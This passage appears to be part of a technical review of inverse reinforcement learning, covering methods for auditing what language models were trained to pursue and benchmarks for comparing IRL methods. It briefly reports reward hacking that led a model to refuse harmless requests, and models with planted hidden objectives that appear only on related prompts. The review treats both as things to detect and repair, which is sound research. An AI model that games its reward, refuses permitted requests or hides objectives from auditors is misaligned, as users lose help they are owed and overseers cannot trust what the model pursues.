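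An AI judge preferred the responses of a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 4,000 demonstrations to those of the original model in 79% of decided comparisons. Further training on the reward inferred from demonstrations raised this to 86%. Without fine-tuning first, training on the inferred reward reached 72%, the same as training on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores the researchers already had.

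### Recovering a known training reward

The other use of IRL is to find out what a trained model was rewarded for. The three studies below share a basic design.

1. Train a starting model by reinforcement learning on a known reward.
2. Give the same prompts to the starting model and the trained model, and record their responses.
3. Fit a reward that scores the trained model's responses higher.
4. Compare this reward with the known one, and retrain the starting model on it.

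Step 3 amounts to training a classifier to tell the two models apart. By the formula above, the odds that a response came from the trained model are proportional to exp(R/α), so a perfect classifier would recover the reward. The studies treat a whole response as a single action, which avoids planning.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained seven models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then used a form of Bayesian IRL to infer a reward that is a weighted sum of text features. The method processes the data in five rounds, using the distribution over rewards from each round as the prior for the next. For toxicity, the final inferred reward gave the higher score to the trained model's response in 75% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter model and 77% for the largest model. In a second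 test, with a helpfulness reward, the figure was 73% for both models.

When retrained with the reward from the first round, the model learned to write nontoxic but useless fragments such as "Edit. And". When retrained with rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text, and toxicity fell about as far as under the true reward.

Bou and colleagues also take the narrowing of the distribution as evidence that the reward has become less ambiguous. Their measure of its spread, the logarithm of the covariance determinant, fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five. But accuracy on pairs hardly changed, at 76.0% and 75.2%, and the narrowing may be partly an artefact of their approximation, which treats the weights as independent. When two features, such as politeness and length, always occur together, the data determine only the sum of their weights. If each weight has a prior standard deviation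 of 1, its correct standard deviation never falls below 0.71. With enough data, the approximation would report a standard deviation close to zero for each weight, even though the data cannot determine either one.

The uncertainty estimates are still useful for flagging unfamiliar text. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into texts, the variance of the reward separated the altered texts from clean ones with an area under the curve of 0.86 to 0.88, where guessing gives 0.5. The toxicity classifier scored at most 0.58.

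### Learning from the cases a reward gets wrong

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) give extra weight to pairs of responses that the current reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. They train a second reward component on these failures alone, with a stricter requirement to separate the two responses. One version finds failures using toxicity labels, and the other uses only the gap between the two scores.

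They used four models with 135 to 410 million parameters and 20,000 pairs for each model family. In the retraining test, a model with 360 million parameters gave toxic responses about 6% of the time when retrained on the new reward, 9% with the reward from standard IRL and 4% with the true reward. The next table compares the rewards recovered from the largest model. The distance is a version of STARC that runs from 0 to 2.

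| Method | Classification score (F1) | Distance to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin IRL | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin, failures found with labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found with labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures found without labels | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

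Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels has the lowest distance from the true reward, but in their figures it has the highest, though it classifies best. An auditor would probably need this version, since someone with reliable labels already knows much of what the reward measures.

Their theorem does not rule this out. It proves that the stricter requirements shrink the set of rewards that fit, but any added requirement does that, right or wrong. Both models choose their responses partly at random, so some pairs are ties, and in others the trained model's response is worse. Requiring a wide gap on those pairs can exclude the true reward.

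### Reconstructing a reward and looking for flaws in it

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) worked with larger models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and five known reward models. Their method trains a reward network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contains four responses from the starting model. It needs only samples from the two models, not their probabilities. With about 50,000 sets of responses, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and known rewards was 0.81 to 0.89. The two rewards also shared about 90% of the responses in their top tenth, where flaws in a reward do the most damage.

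They then retrained the starting model on the reconstructed reward and compared the result with two methods that use no separate reward. One imitates the trained model's responses. The other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes those responses more likely relative to the starting model's own.

| Model | Known reward | Share of the training gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.15 | 0% |
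| Imitation | 3.78 | 68% |
| Retrained on the reconstructed reward | 4.41 | 94% |
| DPO | 4.52 | 99% |
| Original trained model | 4.55 | 100% |

Beigi and colleagues report that retraining recovers 96 to 99% of the gain, but the average scores in the table give 94%, which is still high.

However, retraining from the same starting model is an easier test than it looks. Like the log-policy reward, the log-ratio of the two models reproduces any learned behavior, intended or not, so it passes perfectly if the penalty is also the same. The direct comparison with the known reward is stronger evidence.

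Beigi and colleagues also used the reconstructed reward to look for reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting flaws in its reward model. They split the reward into many small components with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each response using only a few features. They flagged features that contributed unusually heavily to the scores of known hacked responses. For a model that wrote overly long responses, they found 22 such features, including restatement and unnecessary caveats.

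Penalising the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, and the model still refused harmful ones. This shows that the features are useful for repair. But the method first needs perhaps 100 to 500 examples of the hacking, so it is less suited to finding a kind that nobody has noticed.

### Unusual prompts and larger models

An inferred reward can agree with the true one on typical text but miss a behaviour that appears only on rare prompts, just as an error about one rare step barely affected the correlation in the two-state world. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers the behaviour, 50,000 sets of responses would contain about five examples of it.

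*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models with planted objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. The models pursued these objectives only on related prompts. If an IRL method were given only responses to ordinary prompts, the data would contain no evidence of a reward for promoting the dessert.

The probabilities of tokens that a model does not write can contain more information. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning, and lists the tokens whose scores rise most often on ordinary text. The difference in scores is the log-ratio for each token, up to a constant in each context. The method does not fit a reward, but in a model with 52 planted biases it found tokens related to about a third of them. It requires access to the scores,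 which outside auditors often lack.

Unusual wording is another difficulty. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards defined by a log-ratio with rewards from a separate output layer, using six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The log-ratio rewards were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses because they depended more on the particular tokens, but they did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. The audits above fit separate rewards, which may help with wording. In one test on unfamiliar text, Patel and colleagues' reward correctly classified 82% of 10,000 human-written comments, compared with 77% for standard IRL.

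The audited models are also small compared with current ones. Patel and colleagues say the next step is to audit models with more than 70 billion parameters. No test on much larger models seems to have appeared, and *LocusRL* (October 2026) still cited the Alignment Auditor and IR³ as examples of objective auditing.

Interaction may be a harder problem than size. When a model searches the web or talks with a user, it reads text it did not write, so the dynamics are no longer known or deterministic. Successor redistribution then becomes possible again, and treating the whole exchange as one action ignores the information the model received during it.

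### A training reward is not a goal

A training reward is the rule that scores a model's responses during training. The model's own goal, if it has one, is what its behaviour aims at, including in situations that training never covered. A model trained against a toxicity classifier might learn to avoid hurting people, to avoid certain words, or to say as little as possible. All three goals could score well in training but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

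The audits count a method as successful when it returns the training reward. If a model had actually learned to avoid a list of words, a method that discovered this would score worse because its result disagreed with the classifier. Bou and colleagues present their framework as a way to verify "what LLMs are truly trying to achieve", but their tests cannot show that it does this. Beigi and colleagues make the weaker claim that their method does not need the exact training reward, only an objective that explains how behaviour changed.

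A reward function that explains only how training changed a model leaves out whatever stayed the same. If the starting model already flattered its users and training did not affect how often it did so, the recovered function gives flattery no reward. An auditor who wants to know everything a model pursues would need a different baseline, and it is not obvious which one to use.

A better test would use models whose training reward is consistent with more than one goal. Researchers could reward politeness on prompts where polite responses are also short, train many copies, and record whether each copy favours politeness or brevity when the two conflict. They would then give the IRL method each copy's responses to some of the conflicting prompts, because only these can distinguish the two goals, and test whether it predicts that copy's behaviour on new kinds of conflict. All the copies have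 the same training reward, so a method that recovered only that reward would make the same prediction for every copy.

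## Benchmarks and datasets for comparing methods

Researchers who train a language model know the reward they used. Most IRL papers instead use gridworlds and simulated robots, where a known reward is easier to get because the designers wrote one into the program. Yu and colleagues describe the reward for the walker task in Gym-MuJoCo, a popular set of simulated bodies, as a combination of survival, forward movement and a penalty for effort. The demonstrations usually come from a program trained on the task's reward. Such a program fits the standard behavioural models far better than a person does, so a method can do well on these tasks and still fail on human behaviour.

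### Human demonstrations change the results

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, implemented most of the adversarial methods in one program with more than 50 adjustable design choices. They trained over 500,000 agents with different settings. For two simulated-hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, they had demonstrations from both a trained program and a human operator. The best settings depended on whether the program or the human had given the demonstrations. In the table, D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step came from the demonstrator.

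| Design choice | Best with a trained program | Best with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Score used to train the policy | log D − log(1 − D), as in adversarial IRL | −log(1 − D), as in GAIL |
| What the classifier sees | States and actions | States only |
| Limits on the classifier to prevent overfitting | Less important | More important |

A researcher who tuned a method on the program's recordings would therefore choose the wrong score and the wrong inputs for human data. Orsini and colleagues suggest that this is because people pause to think, and because the operators stopped recording when they considered the task done, while the agent always had to act for exactly 200 steps. The agent could not match the operators' pace, which may be why ignoring their actions helped.

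Two tasks are a small sample, and the study scored policies rather than recovered rewards. It also shows that a reward written into a simulator may not be what people pursue. The door task gives the highest reward for a fully open door, but an operator might stop slightly earlier. Some hammer recordings scored so low that Orsini and colleagues suspect the operator failed.

### DERAIL and the imitation library

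*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) uses tiny tasks rather than realistic ones. Each runs quickly and tests for one possible weakness in a method.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Weakness it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Choose a safe route over a gamble | Treating good luck as a choice |
| EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− | Prolong an episode that pays 1 a step, or end one that costs 1 a step | A bias towards long or short episodes |
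| NoisyObs | Find the centre of a grid despite 20 irrelevant inputs | Fitting noise |
| Branching | Make ten correct choices in a row | Poor exploration |
| Parabola | Trace a curve | Trouble with continuous actions |
| LargestSum | Say which half of 50 numbers has the larger sum | Trouble with many inputs |
| InitShift | Start where the demonstrator never went | Dependence on the demonstrated states |
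| ProcGoal | Walk to a goal on a large grid | Failure in unseen states |
| Sort | Put four numbers in order | Failure to learn a general rule |

On the EarlyTerm tasks, two of three GAIL implementations matched the expert when longer episodes were better but did worse than random when shorter ones were better. The third had the opposite bias. The sign of the learned reward causes these biases. When the classifier cannot distinguish the agent from the demonstrator, its output D is 0.5, so the reward −log(1 − D) gives the agent 0.69 per step, while log D subtracts 0.69. If the program also assigns zero value to the end of an episode, the first reward encourages the agent to prolong the episode and the second to shorten it, regardless of what the demonstrator did.

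This bias can inflate results on standard benchmarks. In half of the tasks used by Orsini and colleagues, episodes end early when something goes wrong, such as the robot falling over. The always-positive score did much better than the others on these tasks, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers corrected for how episodes end.

DERAIL is less useful for judging a recovered reward, because its scores are the returns of learned policies and its demonstrators are optimal programs. Freire and colleagues suggest that a suite could test robustness to changed dynamics, but none of DERAIL's tasks changes the dynamics after the demonstrations. In the InitShift task, the demonstrator always heads for the best outcome, which the learner cannot reach, so nothing in the demonstrations shows which of the learner's two outcomes is better. A low score on this task therefore reflects missing information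 rather than a faulty algorithm.

One reason to share code is that implementations differ. The *imitation* library (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) provides tested versions of seven algorithms, including MCE IRL, adversarial IRL, GAIL and behaviour cloning. Its walking tasks have fixed-length episodes, which removes the termination bias. The table gives average returns over five random seeds.

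| Policy | Ant | Half Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −356 | −272 | −60 | −22 |
| Demonstrator | 2,408 | 3,465 | 2,631 | 2,673 |
| Behaviour cloning | 1,953 | 3,446 | 2,243 | 2,512 |
| GAIL | 2,126 | 3,010 | 2,671 | 2,643 |
| Adversarial IRL | −110 | 3,444 | 2,675 | 722 |

Adversarial IRL performed little better than random on the standard Ant task, although Fu and colleagues had reported good results on a version they had modified. Readers could not have known how much the modification mattered without a shared task for comparison.

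In November 2022, developers were still updating the library weekly and had approved 103 contributions in the previous six months. By then, the original code for GAIL and adversarial IRL had not changed in more than four years. The paper that introduced the EPIC distance came with a separate library, evaluating-rewards, for comparing reward functions directly.

### MAGICAL

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) combines human demonstrations with planned changes between training and testing. In its eight tasks, a simulated robot with a gripper moves coloured blocks around a flat workspace, for example to push a block into a corner, line blocks up or sort them by colour. People demonstrate each task in one fixed arrangement. The tests then change the positions, colours, shapes or number of the blocks, or the friction and motor strength, and a final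 test changes everything at once.

Each method learned from ten demonstrations per task. A score of 0 corresponds to doing nothing and 1 to a perfect demonstration.

| Method | Original arrangement | Positions shifted slightly | Positions random | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

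Both methods had mostly learned where to move, and on some tasks the robot made the same movement wherever the blocks were. Toyer and colleagues point out that 14-month-old infants can copy what someone does with an object even when its colour and shape change.

A single average over all the tests would have hidden that changing positions mattered a great deal while changing shapes hardly mattered. The design would suit IRL well, but the published experiments barely test IRL. Behaviour cloning recovers no reward, GAIL leaves no usable one, and apprenticeship learning, the one IRL method that Toyer and colleagues tried, did poorly on most tasks. MAGICAL also scores whole trajectories by their outcome and has no reward for each step, so a researcher cannot measure how far a recovered reward is from the true one. Its changes to the dynamics are deliberately subtle, but a reward that depends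 on the old dynamics may fail only after a large change, such as swapping the buttons in the two-state world.

### What recent papers use

Some papers use both simulated and human data, with a different measure for each. In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) first measured regret in Objectworld, a grid where the reward depends on the distance to certain coloured objects, and in four grids with the objects moved. They then fitted rewards to 18 of 26 recorded paths through a ceramics gallery in Los Angeles.

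The visitors' reward was unknown, so Rusu and colleagues compared simulated paths with four real ones held back for testing. One of their two measures depends only on where each path ends. All the visitors finished where they had started, at the exit, so a simulated visitor who never moved would get a perfect score. That visitor would score badly on the other measure, the average distance from the real path.

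The next table covers eight papers from 2025 and 2026.

| Paper | Environment | Demonstrations from | Main measure | Transfer tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rusu and colleagues | Objectworld | Simulated agent | Regret | Yes |
| Same paper | Museum gallery | Visitors | Distance from real paths | No |
| Tran and colleagues | RecSim (simulated recommendations) and others | Simulated agents | Regret | Yes |
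| Villin and colleagues | Mazes and random worlds | Simulated agents | Regret | Yes |
| Shehab and colleagues | Small grids | Simulated agent | Likelihood of behaviour | Yes |
| Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain | Bus-engine replacement | Simulated manager | Error in the reward | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Mazes, robot kitchen, robot hand, block-pushing | Fixed recordings | Success rate, classification, correlation | No |
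| Kim, Jeong and colleagues | Road crossing and overtaking | People | Actions predicted | No |
| Nyanhongo and colleagues | Seven domains, from a grid to hospital records | Mixed | Identifying the agent | No |

No two of these eight papers share both an environment and a measure, so none of their numbers can be compared directly. None of the environments named comes from DERAIL or MAGICAL. Three papers measure regret after a change of environment, which is the beginning of a common standard, but each uses its own environments. All four tests of transfer use simulated demonstrators, while the two tests that rely entirely on human behaviour measure only how well a method predicts or reproduces that behaviour. Eight papers are too few to show how common each practice is across the field, but they show that there is no standard all researchers follow.

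### How reward models for text got a shared test

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) gave researchers who train reward models on human preferences a shared test. It contains 2,985 prompts, each with two responses, one of which is better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug in the other response's code. A reward model passes an item if it gives the better response a higher score. The test requires agreement about which response is better, but not a known true reward. In earlier preference datasets, labellers disagreed so often that accuracy could not rise much above 60 to 70%.

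RewardBench's simple score made it easy to compare over 80 reward models, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, those with higher scores tended to produce worse language models when used for training.

 

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench, with 1,865 mostly unseen prompts and four responses to each. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original. Across 113 reward models, the new score had a correlation of 0.87 with how well a model picked the best of 16 responses, but it predicted training results much less well. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models, and some of the highest-scoring ones gave little improvement when their base model differed from the one being trained. Picking from 16 responses is similar to the test,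 whereas training can find responses unlike any in it. Researchers still use both versions, as *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) does.

### Measuring progress on robot tasks

Robotics researchers have a similar advantage when the goal is visible. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) released ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 recordings of one robot handling parcels and medicine bottles. Labels mark the stages of each task and any mistakes, such as dropping a bottle. A model estimates from the recording how much of the task is complete.

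The labels let researchers compare methods on the same test, but they depend partly on convention. Wang and colleagues assume that progress rises at a steady rate within each stage and falls at a limited rate during a mistake. Mistakes occur in only one of the 196 parcel recordings, compared with 25 of the 120 bottle recordings. On the bottles, the new model had an average error of 3.3 points out of 100, compared with 3.5 for an earlier model, but the earlier model ordered the moments of a recording more accurately.

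A common alternative measure is whether estimated progress rises over time. Wang and colleagues point out that it penalises a model for correctly lowering its progress estimate after a setback. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports this measure for many models on labelled videos. Among the general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest and GPT-6 Luna lowest.

Accurate progress estimates do not guarantee a good training reward either. If each step's reward is the change in estimated progress, without discounting, the total reward is the final estimate minus the first. Errors in the middle cancel, but an agent can still get a high total by ending in a situation wrongly estimated to be finished. *RoboStep* (2026) tests rewards by training agents on them. It keeps the environment, learning algorithm, training budget and random seeds the same for every method,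 so only the reward source differs.

### Human data with a known reward

IRL has no equivalent of the better response or finished task that evaluators can check in other fields, because an outsider cannot directly observe a person's trade-offs. Datasets rarely contain both human behavior and a known reward.

Paying people by a published rule narrows the gap, but people also care about things other than the payment. Suppose experimenters pay 1 for each step in B of the two-state world, and a participant finds pressing "move" tiresome enough that each press has a reward of −0.2. A method that recovered this person's reward perfectly would be at a STARC distance of 0.19 from the payment rule, and a benchmark that used the rule as ground truth would count that distance as error.

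Varying the pay avoids this problem. If the same person also plays for 2 a step, the two recovered rewards should differ by 1 for each step in B, up to shaping, whatever the person thinks of the buttons. This assumes the person's other motives and noise level stay the same. If the noise level is constant but unknown, adding a third pay level of 4 can test the method, because the recovered reward should change twice as much between pay levels 2 and 4 as between 1 and 2.

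The test seems to need a manageable amount of data, at least in a tiny world. An MCE demonstrator with no dislike of the buttons heads for B 62% of the time at the lower rate and 73% at the higher one. With about 290 independent choices at each rate, the test would detect this difference 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. It would still miss errors that are the same at every pay level, including a dislike of "move" that the method wrongly attributes to A.

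Field experiments are more realistic but give researchers less control. Benchmark organisers could publish a control group's behaviour and withhold the treated group's, which would let researchers compare methods on Todd and Wolpin's test. The organisers would know the intervention but not the participants' reward functions. The trials should include interventions that change the consequences of actions, as well as subsidies.

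Models trained on known rewards, including language models, can supply unlimited data at little cost. They are useful for finding faults in a method, but their mistakes may not resemble human mistakes, and a model's goal may differ from the reward it was trained on.

### What a useful benchmark would contain

None of these sources is enough alone, so a benchmark would need several parts with separate scores.

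| Part | Demonstrators | What the organisers know | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic worlds | Simulated, with several kinds of error | The reward and everything equivalent to it | Reward distance, and regret in changed worlds |
| Paired tasks | People and trained programs on the same tasks | The payment rule | Regret under the rule, and the gap between the two sources |
| Pay experiments | The same people at several rates | Differences in reward | Error in the recovered differences |
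| Field trials | Households or customers | The intervention | Error in predicting the hidden group |

The diagnostic worlds should include cases like InitShift, where the demonstrations don't contain enough information to identify the true reward. In these cases, a method that reports a range of rewards containing the true one should score better than a method that returns a wrong reward with high confidence.

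Each changed environment should alter one thing, as in MAGICAL, and the set should include both large and small changes to the dynamics. For human participants, the organisers would also need to record behaviour in the changed environment, after some practice, to check that people adapt at all.

Benchmarks should put every recovered reward through the same retraining procedure, as RoboStep does, and the true reward too where one exists. They should also include behaviour cloning and the log-policy reward as standard comparisons, to expose methods that recover only the demonstrator's habits.

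The organisers should keep the test environments and the treated groups' behaviour hidden, and replace them from time to time. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other groups' models than for their own, which may mean that developers had tuned their models to the first version.

Scale is the hardest requirement to meet with human demonstrators. A paid experiment can cover a few dozen states, perhaps a few hundred, while methods built for large environments need millions of steps. The benchmark could use simulated demonstrators for the large problems, provided that many variables affect the reward. It could then use the paired tasks to estimate how much worse each method would do on human data. That estimate would be uncertain, since a method's drop in performance on a small task may not carry over to a large one.
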